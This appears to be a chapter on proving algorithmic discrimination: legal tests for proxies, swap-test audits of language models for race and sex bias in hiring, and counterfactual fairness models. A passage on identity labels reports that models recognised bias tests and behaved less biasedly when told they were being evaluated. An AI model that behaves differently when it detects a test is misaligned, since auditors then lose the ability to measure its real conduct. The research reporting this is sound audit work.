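The last column follows from the first model's coefficient for women, −0.457, since *e* to that power is about 0.63. Changing gender and rerunning the second model could not change the result, because Andreeva and Matuszyk had removed gender from it. But the coefficient for working in a typically female occupation went from −0.51 in the first model to −0.61 in the second, because occupation now stood in for some of the missing variable. The two models predicted defaults about equally well. Proxies may not explain all of the remaining gap of 11 percentage points, since the men and women may also have differed in ways that affect repayment, and a rerun cannot separate the two explanations.

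Proxies can distort the test even where the attribute is an input. If a developer trains a program on both recorded sex and hobbies, the program may pick up part of the influence of sex through each. A tester who changes only the recorded sex will then miss the part that comes through hobbies. Many programs read free text and have no field for sex, so testers change a name instead, which has its own problems. In the Finnish case, MTV Uutiset reported the Ombudsman's warning that scoring people by where they lived could also lead to indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin, which was not an input.

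Changing one field can also create a person who could not exist. If the tester changes the analyst's sex but leaves a fourteen-month maternity leave on her record, the comparator is a man who has given birth. Other combinations are possible in principle but absent from the data. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) examines a widely used set of 48,842 records from the 1994 American census. Virtually everyone listed as a husband was male, and all 23 people born in Laos were listed as Asian or Pacific Islander. A tester who changed the race of one of those 23 people to white would have no similar record to check the result against.

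If the tester changes a woman's sex to male but leaves her maternity leave in the record, the program will still return a score. The model was fitted only to its training records, so its output for an unseen combination depends largely on the type of model the developer chose. Logistic regression, which Andreeva and Matuszyk used, applies the same multiplier for gender to every profile, however odd. A more flexible model may give almost any score. The score could therefore fall because the application is strange and not because the applicant is now a man. The tester can check for this by making equally strange changes unrelated to sex and seeing whether the score falls as far. It also helps to count how many training records resemble the altered profile, and to draw no conclusion if there are hardly any. Removing the maternity leave would make the profile possible, but the comparator would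 then differ in more than sex, and the tester would need a theory of what else sex affects.

None of this helps a complainant who cannot get access to the program. The Finnish applicant had an Ombudsman with powers to investigate. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) reported that when someone else complained about Svea Ekonomi's automated decisions, the Data Protection Ombudsman had to order the company to explain the logic to them. Such an explanation may be enough for a points system, where anyone can redo the sum, but not for a large model. The rules of evidence determine whether a court will order disclosure or hold a refusal against the company.

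### When a proxy makes discrimination direct

If the attribute is not an input, a tester with access to the system can change a proxy instead. The legal meaning of the result depends on how closely the proxy tracks the attribute, because a sufficiently close proxy makes the discrimination direct rather than indirect. Under British law, an employer can justify indirect discrimination by showing that its rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, but it cannot justify direct discrimination this way, apart from exceptions such as age.

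The leading British case is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). The council let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she swam free and he had to pay. Although the council wanted only to help pensioners, the House of Lords found direct discrimination, because Mr James would have swum free but for his sex. Lord Bridge, in the majority, rejected a comparison with a woman below pension age, who would also have paid, because pension age depended on sex and so could not be a circumstance that the two shared.

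British judges now ask whether there is an "exact correspondence" between the proxy and the attribute. Everyone whom the proxy disadvantages must have the attribute, but not everyone with the attribute need suffer. Men over 65 swam free at Eastleigh, and this made no difference. If *D* stands for belonging to the disadvantaged group, the test is

P(*a* | *D*) = 1

while P(*D* | *a*) can be much lower. The result depends on whom one counts as disadvantaged. Forty-year-old women also had to pay at Eastleigh, so the correspondence appears only if one compares men and women of the same age.

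By contrast, the UK Supreme Court found no discrimination based on sexual orientation in *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018). A Belfast bakery had refused to make a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage" for Gareth Lee, who is gay. The court held that the bakers objected to the message and would have refused the same order from a heterosexual customer. Supporting gay marriage was not a proxy for being gay, because people of any sexual orientation may support it.

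Weerts and colleagues read the cases as requiring a deterministic link for direct discrimination, while a probable link is enough for indirect discrimination. A deterministic link also gives the tester a definite value to enter when changing the protected attribute. Mr James, at 61, would certainly have reached pension age if he had been a woman. The women's rugby club on the analyst's form has no such definite replacement, because if she had been a man, she might have joined a men's rugby club or taken up chess.

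The European Court of Justice tests whether the proxy is "inextricably linked" to the attribute, which is looser than requiring exact correspondence. In its 2021 ruling on two German employers, the court held that a ban on all visible signs of belief at work was not directly discriminatory, but that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be, since some religions require a head covering. The second ban would also catch somebody with a large political badge, so the claim would have failed if exact correspondence were required.

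Parviainen tries the looser test on a real program for screening CVs. An audit found that the program favoured applicants called Jared and those who had played lacrosse at high school. Women make up only slightly more than half of the people whom a preference for Jareds disadvantages, so the British test is not met. Parviainen argues that the European test probably would be, because the criterion excludes nearly all women, but is less sure about lacrosse, which some women play. I doubt the reasoning about Jared. The criterion excludes nearly all men too, as would a requirement to have won an Olympic medal. Unlike the medal, the name practically never belongs to a woman. But if a rejected woman had been a man, she would almost certainly have had another name and still been rejected, so she lost only a very small chance because of her sex.

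### How many biased programs discriminate directly?

Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that most lawyers who write about biased algorithms are legally mistaken to treat them as a problem of indirect discrimination. They say this approach lets too many defendants justify themselves. In their view, a program can discriminate directly by using a perfect proxy for the protected attribute, such as pension age. It can also do so when the attribute influences the decision although no single criterion matches it exactly, as with a manager who is prejudiced without realizing it. British courts already treat the manager's decision as direct discrimination. Adams-Prassl and colleagues would extend this to a program if the attribute was even one of several causes of its score.

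In *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (2023), Kelly-Lyth describes an employer that trains a program on past applicants who did well. The program learns to give higher scores to people who speak slowly and play certain sports, and women score worse. The employer replies, truthfully, that high scorers are promoted quickly, but the managers who decide on promotion may themselves favour men. Some scholars expect courts to accept the program's accuracy in predicting promotion as a justification. If they are right, a woman who can claim only indirect discrimination will usually lose. Kelly-Lyth thinks courts need not accept it and could make the employer explain why slow speech is relevant to the job. If they did, complainants would have less need to claim direct discrimination.

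One weakness of the comparison with an unconsciously biased manager is that judges decide such cases by inferring how a person was thinking, and a program has no thoughts to infer. The three authors seem to have accepted this difficulty, since in their later paper with Weerts they noted that the cases on unconscious bias contain no clear test that would transfer to a machine, and considered only proxies. Parviainen suggests that an applicant might only have to show that the developer trained the program on real-world data, which presumably reflects past prejudice, and that the program treats her group worse. But that test would cover nearly every hiring program with unequal results. She concedes that employers may have no practical way to remove every trace of a protected attribute from their data.

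Campbell and Smith (2022) argue in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* that discrimination is instead direct when the decision-maker regards the complainant's protected attribute as a reason in favour of the adverse treatment. An employer who has no idea that a purchased program relies on a proxy for sex does not regard anyone's sex as a reason for its decisions, so the discrimination would be indirect even if the proxy were perfect. This is a coherent account of what is especially bad about direct discrimination, but it fits badly with *James*, where the council did not regard being a man as a reason to charge anyone. It would also give employers a reason not to find out how their software works.

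Weerts and colleagues distinguish proxy capacity, which is how well the attribute can be recovered from the proxy, from proxy use, which is whether the program relies on the proxy to someone's disadvantage. Direct discrimination through a proxy requires both. Rerunning the program with the proxy changed tests for use. The proxy need not be the main cause of the result, but it must have had a significant influence on it, and courts disregard mere background facts. In one British case, a manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that she would have kept her job but for being a woman. She lost because the tribunal found that the reason for her dismissal was the end of the relationship.

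A variable's capacity to act as a proxy has to be established from the data, and a single measure of association can hide it. In the census records, the variable for family relationship scores only 0.271 for sex, on a scale from 0 (no connection) to 1 (interchangeable). Most of its categories reveal little about sex, but "husband" and "wife" are almost perfect proxies. The statistical association between birth in Laos and race is just as strong, but it rests on 23 people, and nobody's race determined where they were born. Weerts and colleagues therefore want a causal explanation as well as a statistic.

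They also count combinations of inputs. If a school used to admit only boys, neither having attended it nor being over a certain age identifies someone as a man, but the two together do. A program with thousands of inputs may contain many such combinations that nobody has noticed. But a determined complainant could find one almost anywhere. For any dozen women a program rejected, some mix of postcode, age, browser and hobbies will probably describe all of them and no man in the pool. Requiring a causal explanation removes most of these accidental matches, and testing the combination on people outside the pool should remove more.

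Exact correspondence can also be too strict. Parviainen imagines a program that discards every CV containing the word "maternity". Once it discards a man who worked on a maternity ward, the correspondence is no longer exact. It is odd that this one man should let the employer try to justify a rule it otherwise could not defend. In other direct discrimination cases, British courts ask about the reason for the treatment instead of counting who is affected. A court could avoid the problem by doing the same here, but it would then have to decide what a program's reason is.

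Extending direct discrimination would also limit how developers can correct a bias. In the car-loan data, women were better risks than men, and Andreeva and Matuszyk point out that women gained from the model that included gender. They also note that a lender could easily accept equal proportions of men and women by using a separate model for each. Either approach makes an applicant's recorded gender a ground for the decision, so a rejected man could have his application rerun with his gender changed and, if it is then accepted, sue for direct discrimination.

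## Swapping names and identities in tests of language models

Some employers now screen applicants with language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A language model reads the analyst's CV as text and has no field for her sex, so a tester who wants a male comparator usually replaces her name with a man's and submits the CV again. This is a swap test, an audit that submits the same case twice and changes only a name or other sign of identity.

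Economists first used the method on human employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs, each with a white-sounding or African-American-sounding name. CVs with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, differences in qualifications could not explain the gap.

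In 2023 a team at Anthropic led by Alex Tamkin applied the idea to language models. They inserted different identities into templates for decisions such as hiring and lending and measured how the probability of a "yes" changed. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) examined fairness to the person asking rather than to the person being judged. Its researchers varied the user's name in the chatbot's memory and looked for differences in its answers.

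### How a swap test works

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a large test of the simplest kind. They invented four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers told each of 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to whether each applicant should get a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

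If both applicants in a pair get the same answer, the pair adds nothing to the gap. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the white name got a yes, and *c* the number in which only the black name did. The gap is (*b* − *c*) divided by the number of pairs, and McNemar's test checks whether *b* and *c* differ by more than chance would explain:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

For GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. χ² is about 186, and chance alone would give a value above 10.8 in only one test in a thousand. Four pairs that share an advertisement are not independent, so the researchers also resampled whole advertisements 2,000 times, which gave a 95 percent interval of 1.8 to 2.4 points. None of the 13 later models favoured white names. Seven clearly favoured black names, and the other six showed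 small gaps or none.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, favoured black names most, by 3.0 points. But changing the name changed its answer in 3,643 pairs, and by simple arithmetic about 1,460 of those changes went against the black applicant. Any of these 1,460 applicants could say that a white name would have got them the interview. As *Bostock* shows, an employer cannot answer such a claim by pointing out that other black applicants did well. However, some of the 1,460 may have lost out because of their particular name rather than their race. A tester can check this by swapping one white name for another and counting how often the answer changes.

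Other tests ask for a score. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented CVs from 0 to 100. Instead of building matched pairs, they drew every CV's experience, education, skills and name at random, so that the groups were alike on average. They then estimated a regression of this form, with white men as the baseline:

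score = α + β₁(black woman) + β₂(white woman) + β₃(black man) + controls + error

Black women scored 0.379 points above white men, white women 0.223 above and black men 0.303 below. A test of race alone would have shown black applicants scoring only 0.07 points below white applicants, because the higher scores for black women nearly cancelled the lower scores for black men.

These gaps are small on a 100-point scale, but they matter near a pass mark. If an employer accepted only applicants who scored 80 or more, about 35 percent of them, a black man would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to be accepted than a similar white man, and a black woman 1.7 points more likely. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), by the same researchers, all five models in their later study favoured women and most marked down black men.

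Some of the changes in a language model's decisions after a swap may be noise, even at settings that should make it give the same answer every time. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an audit of a clinical system that chose a different action in 8.7 percent of reruns, and in 17.9 percent where the decision concerned controlled drugs. If swapping the patient's sex changed that system's decision on controlled drugs in 15 percent of cases, it might still have no sex bias.

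Rerunning the test many times does not remove the quirks of individual names. Suppose a tester uses *k* names for each group and submits each name *r* times. Write σₙ for the standard deviation between names in the same group and σᵣ for the standard deviation between runs of the same name. The standard error of the gap between two groups is then

√(2σₙ²/*k* + 2σᵣ²/(*kr*))

More runs shrink only the second term. If σₙ is 0.3 points on a five-point scale, the standard error with two names per group is at least 0.3 points, however often the tester reruns them. With fifty names per group, the minimum falls to 0.06 points.

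A test that finds no gap may just have been too weak to detect one. Young and Matthews asked 17 models to rate pain and decide on opioids for invented patients, whose race and sex they either stated or signalled by name. In the larger of their two studies, they found no difference in any of 1,386 comparisons after correcting for the number of tests. They also showed that pain ratings agreed across identities to within one point out of ten, which is much stronger evidence than failing to find a difference. On opioids, their smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, which would matter a great deal to patients.

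### Why results conflict

Gao and colleagues also tested for the effect of sex, and their result for GPT-3.5 was the opposite of An and colleagues'. Other studies have also produced conflicting results. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) describes an earlier study by Nghiem and colleagues that got both results from the same model.

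| What researchers asked GPT-3.5 to do | Whom it favoured |
|---|---|
| **Decide whether to interview one applicant** (Gao and colleagues) | Men, by 1.9 percentage points |
| **Score several CVs in one prompt, each from 0 to 100** (An and colleagues) | Women, by 0.45 points |
| **Choose among several applicants** (Nghiem and colleagues) | Women |
| **Estimate one applicant's salary** (Nghiem and colleagues; Keita and colleagues) | Men |

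These tests also differed in their CVs, names and wording, and perhaps in the version of GPT-3.5, so the question alone may not explain the disagreement. Lukk held those other factors constant. He wrote 600 appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, and gave them to 14 models. When the models rated one appeal at a time from 1 to 5, black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white ones, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also scored slightly higher. When the same models ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants ranked 0.067 places below white ones, and black claimants had no advantage or disadvantage.

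The reversal may be limited to charity appeals. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for it in hiring, lending and medical triage, using five newer models including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the advantage for black names in ratings of job applicants was about half as large as Lukk found. Being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect of race or sex. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) also reports strong order effects in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A tester who always lists the white applicant first will therefore confuse the effect of position with that of race.

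Vohra and Ravikiran also caught a mistake in their own work. When they reworded the instructions for some of the hiring tests, black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white names. But the black and white names in that subset were on different applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the gap nearly vanished.

A realistic prompt can reveal a gap that a simple one does not. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real CVs with the names changed and told them not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, four open models showed gaps of less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added a real company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, and in some tests told the model to accept only the top 10 percent. Gaps in interview rates rose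 to as much as 12 points, always in favour of black and female applicants.

The pattern was hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured black applicants by 6 to 9 points when they gave yes-or-no answers on applicants to Meta. The gap disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, and came back when the prompt also told them to be selective. Karvonen and Marks suspected that mentions of diversity in Meta's description caused the gap, but it was about as large after they deleted them. The models' stated reasons did not explain the pattern either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet decided differently on 63 CVs depending on the identity, but race and sex never appeared in its written reasoning.

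Test results can depend on the wording of the job advertisement and on the task. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language in an advertisement led some models to favour non-white applicants, while language about cultural fit led some to penalise them. Sorokovikova and Eremenko (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, found negligible differences when models with different assigned identities answered exam questions, but pronounced ones when models gave advice on negotiating a salary.

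Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests on the same ten models. Eight of the tests detected gender bias. When forced to choose, the models mostly leaned towards women, but the text they wrote freely followed traditional stereotypes. The tests' rankings of the models agreed no better than chance. Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.07. An employer who buys a model because it did well on one bias test cannot assume that it would do well on another.

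Gao and colleagues think that developers changed the direction of the bias after 2023 by training models to avoid favouring white and male applicants. This is plausible, but their panel contained only one model from 2023, and that model favoured women when An and colleagues asked it for a score. The safer conclusion is that newer models show small gaps or none on simple prompts. Karvonen and Marks's results are a reason not to infer that the same models are neutral inside a real hiring system.

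### What a name changes

If a tester changes the analyst's name from Emily to Greg, the male comparator should differ from her only in sex. But names also suggest age, religion, region and class. According to *AgentFairBench* (2026), the race signal in the names auditors use varies from name to name and is mixed with socioeconomic status. The paper does not treat its results for Hispanic names as effects of race, because a model may also associate such names with immigrants.

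Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring class from names. But they studied employers in two American cities about 25 years ago, and a language model may have learned other associations. Suppose a model marks down applicants called Lakisha because it associates the name with poverty. The employer could argue that the model penalised class, which American employment law does not protect. An applicant could reply that nearly everyone called Lakisha is black, so the name is a proxy for race. If she is right, the employer's argument would not help it much.

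Researchers have two main remedies. One is to use many names. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 full names for each group and put none on more than 12 CVs. The other is to ask people beforehand what each name suggests and keep only the names that clearly signal the intended group. Lukk and Vohra and Ravikiran both drew their 40 names from a database that political scientists had checked in this way. The choice of list may not matter much. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used three lists with few names in common, and the shifts in the models' answers correlated at about 0.99 across the lists.

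Neither averaging over hundreds of names nor choosing the most distinctive ones isolates race. Averaging removes the quirks of individual names but keeps anything the whole group has in common, including an association with poverty. The most distinctive names signal race more clearly but are less typical, so results from them are weak evidence of how the model would treat a black applicant called David Miller.

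A model may also not associate a name with the same race or ethnicity as people do. Keita and colleagues had four models identify the race or ethnicity behind a sample of the study's applications, which included other clues such as memberships. The models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, black and Hispanic applications almost every time, but only 8 percent of the white ones, which they mostly labelled as impossible to determine. The "white" comparator in such a test is therefore closer to a person of no particular race.

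Some tests include an application without a name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that some models scored named applicants lower than the nameless one and others scored them higher, sometimes for every racial group. Swapping one name for another cannot detect an effect that both names have.

Richer signals of identity are more realistic, but they change more about the comparator. Keita and colleagues gave their male applicants male-coded adjectives such as "decisive" and their female applicants female-coded ones such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women in these terms. Every model gave the male version a higher average salary, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent. The researchers then varied the adjectives separately from the name, title and pronouns in 300 CVs. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths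 of the gap, and the adjectives accounted for the rest.

Whether the adjectives belong in the test depends on the choice between Mike and Vincent in the tenure example. A tester who wants an all-else-equal comparator should give the man the same adjectives as the woman. But if women describe themselves as empathetic because people expect it of women, a tester who wants an adjusted comparator should change the adjectives too. Either way, it helps to report the two effects separately, as Keita and colleagues did.

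Karvonen and Marks signalled race without using names. To anonymous CVs, they added membership of an alumni network for either a historically black college (Howard University or Morehouse College) or Georgetown or Emory. Several models favoured the Howard and Morehouse applicants. A college also signals prestige and academic focus, so the researchers looked inside the models for evidence that race caused the preference.

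A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, or vector. Karvonen and Marks averaged these vectors over texts about black people and over texts about white people, and the difference between the two averages gave them a direction *u* that tracks race. They then replaced each vector *v* with

*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *m*)*u*

where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far *v* lies along that direction and *m* is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit moves every applicant to the midpoint and leaves the rest of the vector alone. It greatly reduced the advantage of the Howard and Morehouse applicants, which suggests that the models were responding to race. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because other associations with black and white people, such as class, could be part of the same direction.

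### Stating the identity outright

A tester can avoid most of these problems by writing "the applicant is a black woman" and changing only those words. The result may be harder to generalise, because few applicants write this on a CV and a model may not respond to the label as it does to a name.

Tonneau and colleagues compared the two methods in 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal and salary advice. They indicated that a user was black or white through a name, a stated identity, earlier conversations or, for some black users, African American dialect. Names and stated identities changed the models' answers in fairly similar ways, with a correlation of about 0.84, but the effects of dialect correlated with those of the other signals at only about 0.49. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals favoured black users and others favoured white users. The answers varied more with how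 race was signalled than with the race itself, so testing one signal cannot replace testing the others.

An explicit label may also alert a model that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank four identical applications under names associated with different races, then asked them in a separate session what the request had been for. In 89 percent of cases the models described it as a test of fairness or bias. They had also ranked the four applicants equally every time. *Value Leakage* (2026) offers more direct evidence that being tested can change a model's behavior. Telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced their bias, although that bias came from the models' own values and was not demographic.

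Lukk found a similar difference when he asked models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the appeals were identical except for names associated with different races, most models split the money equally. When the appeals described different circumstances, the average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. To separate race from need, Lukk rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often with each story across the prompts. As a result, no single prompt looked like a test or contained two people who were alike except for race.

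One explanation is that models discriminate less when they recognise a test. Lukk also mentions a more charitable one, that the amounts match because claimants with identical needs should get the same amount. Vohra and Ravikiran's test gives this some support, since the models also tied applicants who differed only in a hobby. But this explanation does not account for why the gaps grew when the contrast was less obvious. A careful tester would run the disguised version anyway, because real applicants rarely come in identical sets of four.

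### When the same answer is wrong

All of these tests treat any difference between the two answers as a fault, but sometimes the right answer depends on the attribute. If a young American asks whether the government could draft them into the army, the correct answer under current law is different for a man and a woman. A model that gives both the same answer passes the swap test but misinforms one of them.

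Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for language models. In 32 of them, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring group differences. The researchers wrote eight new sets of 2,000 questions each, half of which call for treating two groups differently and half for treating them the same. One question concerns a clothing shop that forbids employees to wear anything on their heads. Under American law, the shop may refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap but must reasonably accommodate a hijab.

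Their measure of difference awareness uses the questions that call for different treatment. If *A* is the number of questions on which the model picks the correct group, *B* the number on which it picks the wrong group and *C* the number on which it treats the groups alike,

DiffAware = *A* / (*A* + *B* + *C*)

A model that always treats the groups alike scores 0 on difference awareness, and one that guesses scores about a third. A companion measure, contextual awareness, covers the opposite mistake of treating groups differently when the model should not. Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that common ways of reducing bias can worsen difference awareness, since a model that learns to avoid all distinctions also avoids the correct ones.

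*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models can often identify the relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. Across four benchmarks and ten models, asking a model to identify any differences that mattered before deciding worked significantly better than asking for the decision in one step.

The correct answer is easiest to settle when it is a matter of fact or law. Half of Wang and colleagues' eight question sets are about values instead, such as whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit black management analysts. People who disagree about affirmative action will disagree about the right answer, and no test can settle the disagreement. Wang and colleagues sensibly keep the two kinds of question apart and advise against averaging across all eight sets.

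A swap test can allow for this where each version of a question has a known answer. The tester then compares how often the model is right for men and for women, instead of expecting the same words for both. Tonneau and colleagues took a simpler approach and used only questions whose correct answer does not depend on race or sex. Neither approach works as well in hiring, where there is no list of correct scores. If the analyst and a man each have an unexplained fourteen-month gap in their CVs, someone running a swap test would expect the same score for both. Someone who thinks childcare is more likely to explain the woman's gap than the man's, and that she should not lose marks for it, would expect her score to be higher.

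## Building a comparator from a causal model

To credit the analyst with the experience she lost, a tester has to work out how much she lost and why. A swap test cannot show this, because it changes the signs of identity on a CV but leaves the career as it was. A causal model can, but it requires some strong assumptions. Its equations describe how sex affects the other facts about a person, so a tester can use them to calculate the record the analyst would have had as a man.

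Machine learning researchers mostly build on *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017). The paper defines a prediction for a person as counterfactually fair if it has the same distribution in the actual world and in one where their protected attribute was different.

### One applicant, three comparators

Suppose an employer's program scores applicants like this:

Score = 5 × years of experience + test result − 8 if the CV lists a women's association

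An applicant has 8 years of experience and a test result of 78, and she lists the association. She scores 40 + 78 − 8 = 110. The program does not use her sex. Suppose also that being a woman reduces experience in this occupation by 2 years on average and has no effect on the test result.

A structural causal model is a set of equations stating how each variable results from its causes and from unobserved background factors. Formally it has three parts: the background factors *U*, the observed variables *V*, and a set of functions *F*, one for each observed variable. No variable may cause itself by a roundabout route. With *A* = 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, a model of this applicant is

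*E* = *U*ₑ − 2*A*

*T* = *U*ₜ

*M* = *A* × *U*ₘ

where *E* is experience, *T* the test result and *M* membership of the association. The background factor *U*ₑ is the experience a person would have had as a man, and *U*ₜ is whatever determines the test result. *U*ₘ is 1 for people who would list a women's association if they were women, and 0 for everyone else.

Kusner and colleagues find the counterfactual in three steps, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

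1. **Abduction.** Infer the background factors from the record. A woman with 8 years of experience must have *U*ₑ = 10. Her test gives *U*ₜ = 78, and her membership gives *U*ₘ = 1.
2. **Action.** Replace the attribute's value with another, here *A* = 0. (Some critics deny that anyone can coherently do this to race or sex.)
3. **Prediction.** Recompute everything downstream. Her experience becomes 10 years, her test result stays at 78, the association disappears, and the program gives 50 + 78 = 128.

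The requirement itself is

P(*Ŷ*_{A←a}(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*_{A←a′}(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

- *Ŷ* is the program's prediction, here the score, and *y* is any value it might take.
- *A* is the protected attribute, *a* is the person's actual value and *a′* is any other possible value.
- *X* stands for the other observed facts, and *x* for this person's record.
- *U* stands for the background factors, which abduction estimates.
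- The subscript *A←a′* means that the tester has set the attribute to *a′* and recomputed everything that depends on it.
- The part after the vertical bar is the evidence used for abduction. It says *A* = *a* on both sides because the evidence always concerns the person as she actually is.

The two sides must be equal for every *y* and every *a′*. For this applicant, the left side gives 110 with certainty and the right side gives 128. The program is therefore not counterfactually fair, although it never reads anyone's sex.

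The definition uses probabilities because the record does not always show the background factors. For example, a man with 10 years of experience and a test result of 78 scores 128. His CV does not show whether he would have listed a women's association if he had been a woman. If a quarter of the women in the field list one, his score as a woman would be 118 with probability 0.75 and 110 with probability 0.25.

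A tester could use less than the full model. Suppose the employer accepts everyone who reaches the cut-off. The applicant scored 110 and fails with a cut-off of either 115 or 120, so the table shows whether each comparator does better.

| What the tester changes | Comparator's score | Cut-off of 115 | Cut-off of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only a sex field that the program ignores** | 110 | rejects | rejects |
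| **The association too** | 118 | accepts | rejects |
| **The association and the 2 lost years** | 128 | accepts | accepts |

At a cut-off of 115, only the first tester clears the employer. At 120, only the third finds against it.

### What a counterfactually fair program would do

Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it depends only on things that the attribute does not affect. The simplest way to comply is to use only observed facts of that kind, which here means the test result, but in many real problems there are few or none. Other methods estimate the background factors and use those instead. For example, the employer could score people on 5*U*ₑ + *T*, which means adding 2 years to every woman's experience and ignoring the association. The applicant would score 128, and she would have scored the same had she been a man.

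To do this, the program has to know each applicant's sex. A man with 8 years of experience and a test result of 78 would score 118, while a woman with the same experience and test result would score 128. At a cut-off of 120 the employer would reject him and accept her, and he would have the same direct discrimination claim as a man turned down by a lender with a separate model for each sex. So whenever sex has affected the inputs and the employer wants to use them, no program can pass both the causal test and a rerun with the recorded sex changed. Better software will not remove this conflict, because it comes from the choice of comparator.

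Kusner and colleagues defend using the protected attribute with an example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group are more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars and ignores race will overcharge this group. If the insurer also uses race and the relationships are linear, an ordinary regression subtracts the part of the preference for red that is associated with race and keeps the part that signals aggression.

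The researchers tested their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting each student's first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and the law school admission test (LSAT). One fair model assumed that an unobserved trait, "knowledge", influenced all the scores. The other removed the average effects of race and sex from earlier grades and LSAT scores and used what was left. The fair models were modestly less accurate, with typical prediction errors of 0.929 and 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything and 0.894 for one that only dropped race and sex. To check fairness, the researchers generated counterfactual students from their own fitted model, so the results of the check depend on that model being right.

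*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a newer method that averages a person's actual and counterfactual predictions, weighting each by how common that value of the attribute is. If half the applicants are women, this applicant scores (110 + 128) / 2 = 119, and her male counterfactual gets the same score. She would pass with a cutoff of 115 but fail with a cutoff of 120. The paper also extends the counterfactual fairness requirement from single predictions to prediction sets, which can contain several plausible outcomes.

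### Counting only some of the routes

Sex affects the applicant's score by two routes. It reduces her experience, which lowers her score by 10 points, and it leads her to list the association, which lowers her score by 8. Counterfactual fairness counts both routes, while path-specific fairness counts only those that somebody has judged unfair and leaves the others as they are.

An employer might accept that it shouldn't penalise the association but insist that experience matters for the job. Only the effect of the association then counts, so the comparator keeps the applicant's 8 years of experience without the association penalty and scores 118. The applicant has a complaint if the cut-off is 115 but not if it is 120. Someone else might think it fair to mark down the association, perhaps because it is a lobbying group and the program treats all lobbying groups alike, but unfair to rely on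 experience that women had less chance to gain. That comparator has 10 years of experience and the association, and scores 120, which meets either cut-off.

The judges in *Purvis* made a choice of this kind when they disagreed about whether the pupil's violence belonged to his comparator. A path-specific model requires the tester to state that choice for every causal path, but it does not determine which choice is right.

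The effects of the two routes add up to the total difference here because the formula is linear. Suppose instead that the program deducted the 8 points only from people with less than 10 years of experience. Removing the association would still add 8 points, but restoring the 2 years would add 18, since it would also cancel the deduction. Doing both would add 18 as well. The separate effects would then add up to 26 points, 8 more than the total difference, and a tester would need another rule to divide that overlap between the routes.

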